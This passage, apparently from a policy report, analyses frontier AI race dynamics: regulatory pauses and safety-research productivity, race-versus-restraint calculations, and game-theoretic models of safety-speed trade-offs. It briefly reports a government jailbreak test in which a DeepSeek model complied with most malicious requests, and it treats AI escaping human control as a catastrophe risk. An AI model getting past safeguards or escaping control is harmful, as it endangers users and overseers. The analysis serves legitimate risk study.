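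### Why a limit on danger can conflict with a limit on delay

A government that fears a rival may want to promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Gan's ceiling is 0.049 a month for all companies together, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. His one-year limit applies at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake at any point.

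Without any safety research, the final system in the scenario would have an operating hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To reduce it that much, researchers need ln 57, or about 4.05, units of safety knowledge, where each 0.69 units halves the hazard. If all computing power went to safety research, learning would be only 2.74 times as fast as usual, or 0.236 units a month. Reaching the ceiling would therefore take at least

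4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 of the full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay. If safety research has a fraction a of its fitted productivity, the minimum becomes 17.2/a months, which is more than 30 if a is below 0.57. A regulator who can't rule out productivity that low can't guarantee both promises. Rearranging the pause or the research doesn't help, because the researchers would still have too little time to learn enough.

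The 0.57 limit is generous because it assumes that safety research gets all the computing power for the whole 30 months, leaving none for development. Gan also finds a policy that works in practice if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer puts all computing power into safety for the first year, then follows its original path with the small research share described above and puts the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy can keep both promises.

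Under the guarantee, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during that time, although companies would have no revenue from customers to pay for it. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the policy that provides the guarantee with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of full-time safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore reduce the loss required for the guarantee, even if it did not improve the research itself.

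The limit of 0.57 is specific to this scenario. With a 36-month takeoff, it falls to 0.50. A lower full-speed risk doesn't change the limit, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent but the ceiling stayed at 0.049, the limit would be only about 0.21.

If research proves weak and the regulator keeps the ceiling, development misses the deadline by a wide margin. Gan's method of enforcing the ceiling delays development by 25 months at half the fitted productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. The total risk can also be higher than at full speed, by 6.6 percentage points at half productivity and 20.1 at a quarter, because a modest hazard adds up over so many months. These increases assume that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling at half productivity lowers the risk from 93.5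 to 88.1 percent, but development takes even longer.

Even when both promises hold, a monthly ceiling only weakly limits total risk. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The actual risk under his policies is much lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on cumulative hazard would control total risk directly, though it would face the same deadline.

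### Worst cases and expected values

Gan's joint promise is a worst-case guarantee, since it must hold at every level of research productivity the regulator can't rule out. An expected-value calculation weights each possible level by its probability and can lead to a different policy.

Suppose safety research either has its fitted productivity or is useless, and the regulator can choose full speed, compute floors or the one-year pause in the table above. The floors give the lowest expected risk if the chance that research is useless is below about 27 percent, and the pause does if the chance is higher. Full speed is never the best of the three, and it beats the floors only if that chance is above about 92 percent. A regulator who considers only the worst case chooses the pause, however unlikely that case is, because if research is useless the risk is 70 percent with the pause, 75 percent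 at full speed and 80 percent under the floors.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan uses a third criterion, which selects the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra risk a rule leaves compared with the best rule the regulator could have chosen if she had known how productive safety research is. Among the three choices above, the worst-case regret is 58.6 points for full speed, 10.1 for the floors and 3.8 for the pause, so this criterion also selects the pause. It gives the bleakest case less influence than a pure worst-case rule does, because it also penalizes policies that miss a large opportunity to reduce risk.

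Worst-case reasoning doesn't require the regulator to assign a probability to every level of research productivity, but she still has to decide which levels to take seriously. If she includes zero, nobody can guarantee that the hazard will stay below the final system's unprotected hazard. An expected-value calculation avoids this problem but depends on probabilities for which there is almost no evidence.

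A regulator can also use expected value to handle uncertainty about the danger and a worst-case guarantee to handle uncertainty about the company. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned about its technology or how much it cares about harm to others. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, which they can't reverse, and by waiting. The regulator sets the speed limit at the pace she would choose for expanding the technology herself, using only her own information, and revises it as she learns more.

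Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe and producing benefits worth 10 a year, and a 10 percent chance of causing permanent harm worth 200. A one-year test will show whether it is safe. Deploying it now brings an expected gain of 9 during that year and an expected loss of 20, so the regulator wants to wait. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm expects a gain of 9 and a loss of only 2, so it wants to deploy immediately. The speed limit prevents it from doing so until the test is complete.

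If the company later has private evidence of danger, it may choose to go slower than the limit. The regulator has no reason to object, because evidence bad enough to stop a company that cares less about harm than she does would also be bad enough to stop her. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this to prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee over everything the company might know and a wide range of ways it might underweight harm. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Companies may expect the government to give in if it would later have reason to replace its pacing policy.

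The guarantee covers only uncertainty about the company. The regulator still chooses the limit by expected value, using her own probability that the technology is dangerous. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe, but she can then set the right limit only if she knows how quickly they can do so. This speed is essentially Gan's unknown safety productivity, and if she overestimates it, she will set the wrong limit even if every company obeys.

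Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be. They judge that a 2023 open letter's call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, before the hack of the AI company Hugging Face that the AI Futures Project cited in August as an example of a safety incident. Under their rule, evidence of that kind could justify a lower limit.

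## Theory: one country's or company's case for building before a rival

A government can limit how fast its own companies develop AI, but not how fast a foreign rival does. People therefore often argue for racing on the grounds that if we don't build superintelligence, the rival will, and that would be worse. Whether this is right depends on how likely the rival is to build it, how dangerous a race would be, and how much worse the rival's success would be than ours.

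### The calculation

On a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0, let V_us be the value of our side building AI successfully, V_them the value of the rival doing so, and V_0 the value of nobody having built it yet. V_0 includes the chance to build it more safely later. Let w be our chance of winning a race and q the chance that the rival builds anyway if we hold back. The risk of catastrophe is r in a race and r′ if the rival builds without one. Then

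racing = w(1 − r)V_us + (1 − w)(1 − r)V_them

holding back = q(1 − r′)V_them + (1 − q)V_0.

Suppose, for example, that w is 0.7, r is 0.3 and r′ is 0.2. Our success is worth 1, the rival's is worth 0.5, and nobody building yet is worth 0.9. Racing is then worth 0.595. Holding back is worth 0.4 if the rival builds and 0.9 if it doesn't, so racing is better only if q is above 0.61.

If the rival's success is worth 0.8, the limit rises to 0.93. If it is worth more than about 0.83, our side should hold back even when the rival is certain to build, because the lower risk then outweighs the chance of winning.

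The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input (value in the example) | Lower value | Race if q is above | Higher value | Race if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the rival's success (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Chance of winning a race (0.7) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Risk in a race (0.3) | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Risk if the rival builds alone (0.2) | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
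| Value of nobody building yet (0.9) | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

A ten-point change in the race risk moves the limit by 17 points, so disagreement about risk matters a great deal. But the value of the rival's success matters most, because if V_them equaled V_us, racing would only add risk. Better evidence might settle how risky a race is, but the value of a rival's success depends partly on what people care about.

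A developer could also want to win because it is more careful than its rival, though every company has an incentive to believe this about itself. The formula leaves out this difference in care by giving both sides the same risk in a race. Between two companies in the same country, greater care may be the main argument for racing, since the public has less reason to care which of them succeeds. Suppose the rival company's success is worth 0.9. If both companies carry the same risk in a race, ours should never race. If our company's AI carries a 20 percent risk and the rival's carries 40 percent, racing is better when q is above about 0.49.

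The formula also assumes that if we race, the rival always does too. If the rival's plans don't depend on ours, we will sometimes race and end up building alone, which is worth 0.8 at a 20 percent risk. The limit on q then drops from 0.61 to 0.34. Racing is therefore much harder to justify if it would provoke a rival who might otherwise hold back.

### How bad a rival's success would be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and Trammell's co-author, put V_them very low in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would let a dictator replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient robots and detect any disloyalty, so the dictatorship, unlike past ones, might never end. He feared that the Chinese Communist Party could impose such a system at home and dominate other countries by force.

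He expected a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to be as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thought such a lead could even let a country destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be launched.

If we represent this view by setting V_them to 0.1 and q to 0.9, racing is better unless its risk of catastrophe is above about 78 percent. Aschenbrenner gives no such numbers, but they show why someone with his view of China could accept a very dangerous race.

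Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, construct a similar case to criticise it. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. The American government considers Chinese military dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance.

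This conclusion depends mostly on ranking the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese system would carry the same 10 percent risk, and that American success and continued restraint are both worth 1. The United States should then hold back if a controlled Chinese superintelligence would be worth more than about 0.56.

A government concerned with its own survival may well rank the two disasters equally, but humanity has less reason to. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling the wartime bomb programme, said that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than risking the end of mankind. People under a dictatorship may eventually recover their freedom, and even a permanent dictatorship could leave many lives worth living. But one that caused enough suffering could be worse than extinction, and V_them would then be negative. If V_them is −0.5, the limit on q falls to about 0.40.

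### The argument for a large lead

Aschenbrenner also argued that winning by a wide margin would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could use six months of its lead for extra safety work at a critical point, which he called "cashing in" part of the lead. A country only two months ahead would have no time to spare.

In the example, suppose a large lead raises the chance of winning to 90 percent and cuts the race risk to 15 percent. Racing is then better if q is above about 0.19. If the two sides are evenly matched and the risk is 40 percent, q must be above 0.90. But a large lead also makes it safer to hold back, because a rival two years behind is unlikely to finish during a six-month pause. The argument therefore supports gaining a lead more clearly than it supports continuing at full speed afterwards.

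Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, makes a similar case. It contrasts a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones with one in which the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic expects close competition to push companies into releasing models without adequate safety measures and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It therefore recommends tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures would widen the lead by slowing the rival, so they don't require American companies to develop AI faster.

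Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If this means a Chinese project would carry a 40 percent risk instead of 20 percent, the limit on q falls from 0.61 to 0.51. But the evidence is indirect, because the test measures how easily people can misuse a model, and a model that refuses malicious requests could still escape human control.

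Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If the company is right that competition will continue, falling behind is less disastrous than Aschenbrenner feared, which weakens the case for taking large risks to stay ahead. Anthropic still regards China leading in AI as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

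Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims independently. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider evidence against its beliefs about China.

### Dangers that come from racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption usually used to justify a race to superintelligence also implies that the race is more dangerous. The assumption is that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They think this would require a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also give researchers little time to develop methods of control, and a system that can defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if people lost control of it.

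Anyone who lowers V_them because of this advantage should therefore also raise r. If the rival's success is worth nothing and the sudden jump raises the race risk from 30 to 50 percent, the limit on q is 0.61, as in the original example.

Katzke and Futerman also warn of war. A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and find problems with all of them:

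- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The United States could keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide.
- China might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but this would require a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure about the risk of a preventive attack in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that both countries have nuclear weapons, so attacking seemingly harmless research would be an enormous gamble. They still think the risk could become serious if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, or if a race worsened the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced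 chips.

The third danger that Katzke and Futerman describe would remain even if the United States won and kept control of its system. The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower everyone else in the country, so winning might end American democracy. This possibility lowers V_us and narrows the gap that justified racing.

Suppose a race has a 10 percent chance of causing a war as bad as any other catastrophe. In the original example, this raises the limit on q from 0.61 to 0.73. However, holding back would not necessarily avoid war, because the United States might also attack a Chinese project. If a project by China alone carries the same risk, the limit falls to 0.68. If American success is also worth only 0.8 because of the danger to democracy, the limit rises to 0.84.

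Rendall and colleagues use similar points against Aschenbrenner's plan. He expected the United States to build a commanding lead and then offer China a deal in which China would accept safety rules in exchange for shared benefits and a promise not to interfere. They reply that China might attack before the United States was far enough ahead, and that an American government with such power might not make safety a priority.

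They also doubt that China is currently racing. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. But they think China might start racing if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way. If so, q depends partly on American policy, and a high estimate of q could be partly self-fulfilling. However, public behaviour is weak evidence of secret plans, and Aschenbrenner expected China to make a serious effort only once the importance of AGI became obvious.

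### When both sides can hold back

The formula covers only one side's decision, but the rival faces the same choice, and the result depends on both. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would prefer that neither did. For example, suppose a weapon costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. If only one side builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Both sides therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had.

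In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable. The table below applies the formula to two evenly matched sides (w = 0.5) and keeps the other original inputs except where stated.

| Inputs | Neither builds | We build alone | Both race | Rival builds alone | Result |
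|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 | Each races only if the other does |
| Risk of 5% alone and 15% in a race | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Rival's success worth 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 | Holding back is best anyway |
| Nobody building yet worth 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 | Both prefer a race to mutual restraint |

The last row describes people who expect very large benefits from AI soon. On Bostrom's person-affecting figures, never building AI would be worth only about 3 percent as much as a successful launch. Leaders who reasoned this way would have little interest in an agreement to stop permanently, though they might still accept a temporary pause.

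In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher derives the point at which the game changes. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control, W the gain from winning compared with nobody building, and D the loss from a catastrophe on the same scale. If the other side holds back, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, so that mutual restraint is stable, when

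p > W ÷ (W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The cut-off in the original example is 10 percent because success would add only 0.1 to the value of nobody building, while a catastrophe would destroy 0.9.

The teacher was answering Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same as firing it. Ash concluded that nobody would hold back unless the chance of catastrophe was well above 50 percent. The teacher's formula shows that a much smaller chance can be enough, and that the cut-off doesn't depend on how bad losing would be.

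But how bad losing is does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At an 11 percent risk, just above the cut-off, each side should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other will. At a 20 percent risk, 44 percent is enough. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that 44 percent rises to about 62 percent. So Ash's worry is a good reason to demand strong verification, even though it doesn't turn the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

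Katzke and Futerman also call the situation a trust dilemma, but two numbers in their payoff table seem to be swapped. As printed, each side does best by cooperating whatever the other does, which contradicts their text. With those numbers switched back, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so.

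They infer that verification would not need to be close to perfect, and expect the huge data centres needed for superintelligence to be easy to detect. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unstable because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. The disagreement is partly about detection and partly about payoffs. In the original example with evenly matched sides, the required confidence is 56 percent, because mutual restraint is only slightly better than building alone. Detection may also get harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

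*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that can each pause for maximum safety or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause when a catastrophe seems bad enough, but both may race when it seems less bad, especially if they are nearly level. Between these cases, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

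In a simplified version of their model, two equally capable states each win half the time if both put safety first, but a state that races alone always wins. If the loser gets nothing, a state does better on average by racing against a cautious rival unless a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint easier to sustain.

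Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive in their model, since neither side can count on winning. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, a pause can be in a country's interest, depending on how governments judge the danger. Models with many companies, or with races that unfold over time, can give different results.

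### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers could build too early even if none of them cared about winning. Suppose each one wants what is best for everyone and would build only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was below 20 percent. The true risk is 30 percent, and their independent estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build. With five developers, the chance that at least one builds is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. Whether anyone builds depends on the lowest estimate, which averages about 15 percent among ten developers.

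*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that finds it is the only one willing to build should suspect that it has underestimated the danger.

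Rivalry makes the problem worse because a cautious developer may decide to race even if it has estimated the risk correctly. In a group of ten, that developer faces a 79 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will build, which is above the original limit of 61 percent.

In the published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and his co-authors recommend discouraging people from acting alone in such cases. If the ten developers agreed to build only when their average estimate was below 20 percent, they would go ahead by mistake less than one time in a thousand. This assumes that their errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and train similar systems may all make the same mistake, and averaging would not correct it.

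The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the three philosophers concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. A rule against acting alone can also block good projects that most people underrate. This objection is strong when society can reverse a mistake, but weaker for extinction, because the only history people can examine is one that humanity survived.

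One country could also make everyone safer by solving the problem of aligning AI and publishing the solution. Rendall and colleagues argue that other countries would probably adopt it, since none benefits from losing control of its own system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the original example, reducing the rival's risk from 20 to 10 percent would raise the value of holding back from 0.40 to 0.45 if the rival built anyway.

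## Theory: what happens when every rival makes the same calculation

To predict what rivals will do when each responds to the others, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival gains by changing only its own choice.

When each rival chooses what is best for itself, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose two companies race for a prize worth 1, and each can test its AI for a month before launch. If both test, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and each has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, so each expects 0.45. If only one tests, the risk is 15 percent and the other company's chance of winning rises to 80 percent. The company that skips the test then expects 0.68 and the one that tests expects 0.17. If both skip it, the risk is 20 percent and each expects 0.40. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by skipping the test whatever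 the other does, so both skip it and expect 0.40 instead of 0.45, with twice the risk of catastrophe.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

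Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader were perfectly safe, the runner-up could overtake it by being less careful. The runner-up stops cutting safety once it would rather let a safer leader win. In equilibrium, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0.5, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.05 raises the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 90 percent.

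The table shows the average risk when teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is 1, a team can make up for any lack of capability by giving up all safety.

| Inputs | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 72% | 67% |
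| Enmity 1 instead of 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum capability 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

These results fit the general findings of *Racing to the precipice* that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases it. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but if it learns that it is weak, it knows it can win only by cutting safety. Stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead.

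In the table, most of this increase comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning about rivals as well lowers the risk in the first two rows and raises it in the last. Real developers test their own systems, so the no-knowledge column is not a realistic option.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each firm's expected payoff. For the two teams in the first row, complete information reduces that payoff from 0.75 to 0.44, even though each team uses the information as well as it can.

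### Why safer technology or better information may not help

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when countries deploy a risky technology before learning how to minimise its dangers. They find that if the rivalry is moderate, or the trailing country is not very capable, that country won't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable country trailing in a bitter rivalry has more reason to risk deploying it early.

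Suppose a laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning if it waits, with no risk of disaster. If it deploys now, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise it wins. Winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Deploying now is better if losing is worth less than about 0.67.

Now suppose safety research cuts the risk of deploying early to 20 percent. The laggard will deploy if it values losing at less than about 0.78. A laggard that values losing at 0.7 would have waited before but now deploys, so the safety advance has raised the risk of disaster from zero to 20 percent. A much larger advance would do less harm, because the laggard would still deploy but with little risk.

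*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models countries that trade safety for performance in a race for a dangerous military technology. The model also includes decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves a country's chance of winning. In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

They also find that when countries reveal their AI capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

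### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

Once the number of firms passes a critical point, even the winner can expect to lose from achieving AGI, but the firms keep racing. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and every firm loses 4 in a catastrophe. Winning then has a negative expected value if the risk of catastrophe is above 20 percent. If the risk would be 15 percent with two firms and 30 percent with five, the critical point is between two and five firms.

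With five firms, winning is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, but letting another firm win is worth −1.2. Each firm therefore races if it expects another to build AGI, but would prefer to stop if it could be sure that no other firm would. Dziuda, one of the economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

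Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the market is below the critical size and raises it above that size. Dziuda said that when there are few competitors, more resources can let them pursue both safety and new capabilities. In a crowded market, each firm races mainly to keep others from winning, so extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one.

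The economist David Tan reaches a starker conclusion. In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two countries race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the winner gains V. A failure costs each country D. A country prefers to deploy first if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The left side is the value of leading and the right side is the value of following. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and the country deploys whenever V is above I/π, however large the catastrophe would be. With no rival, the country would deploy only if V were above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region.

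For example, if I is 1, π is 70 percent and D is 10, a racing country deploys once the prize exceeds 1.4. Without a rival, it would wait until the prize exceeded 5.7. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until it exceeded 10. If D rises to 100, the threshold without a rival rises to 44, but the racing threshold stays at 1.4.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each country thinks it is the more careful one. In the original example, suppose a country believes its rival has only a 60 percent chance of success. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10 × 0.1 = 1, which covers the cost of deployment. The country would deploy even if the prize were worth almost nothing. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster to do little by itself to slow the race, and says such a disaster could accelerate it.

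The cancellation depends on one country deploying with the same risk if the other holds back. This is the single-actor calculation with the rival certain to build. If restraint instead has an even chance of preventing deployment altogether, the first country deploys only when the prize is worth more than about 3.6, or about 23 if D is 100, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In their model, countries choose before a race has started, and mutual restraint can last if a catastrophe would cost more than winning would gain.

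Tan's remedies change what the winner and loser receive. A country could post collateral and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate, but in his model the collateral has to be 2D to match the planner's choice. He admits that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, though smaller amounts would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower 43 percent would raise the racing threshold to the planner's 10. However, a country that had gained complete dominance might not keep its promise to share, and the model includes nothing that would force it to.

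### When danger can restrain a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two rival firms can restrain each other without a government. The firms continually adjust their speed and can see each other's progress. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, where full-speed development is 1. There is no danger while safety work can handle the most capable AI. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

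A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The actual hazard may rise as AI gets further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give perpetual racing the same value. The result depends on two cut-offs, shown here with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
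|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of pacing. If the danger is below it, they would rather take the risk. The upper cut-off is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is above it, the leader gains by slowing down anyway, at least for a while.

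Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Each firm's future is worth 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both firms prefer that both pace. But if one firm always races, a slightly more capable firm that slowed down until the other caught up would get only 0.340, so it races too. Between the cut-offs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

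A hazard below the lower cut-off can still be large. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms race, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent within one unit of time and 86 percent within five. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits, and their discount rate is three times the growth rate of those profits under joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society.

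Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier, because firms give up less speed. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cut-offs, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the danger instead grows in proportion to AI's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how fast safety advances.

The firms find it harder to restrain each other if they can hide their progress. Suppose a new system becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other inputs unchanged, pacing can last only if L is below about 0.61 units of time. For comparison, the firms' profits double in about 0.69 units when both race.

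If the hazard is above the upper cut-off, pacing can last however long the lag. If it is below the lower one, even immediate disclosure won't sustain pacing. Between the two cut-offs, outside evaluators working inside the companies could make pacing last by revealing progress before deployment. The model assumes a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, so it leaves out accidents during internal testing. The risk of such accidents would be another reason to have these evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the frontier.

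### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies in the takeoff scenario Gan used to study pauses. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. If it is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, it wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

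Gan asks how much cumulative hazard a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. If the companies chose one pace together, they would need a reduction of only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A company choosing alone requires about 8.3 points, for two reasons:

- Its speed endangers all three companies' future profits, but it counts only its own. This triples the requirement to 0.75 points.
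- A month's delay makes it less likely to win the prize. This adds 7.5 points.

| Case | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each also counts the harm it causes the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
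| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

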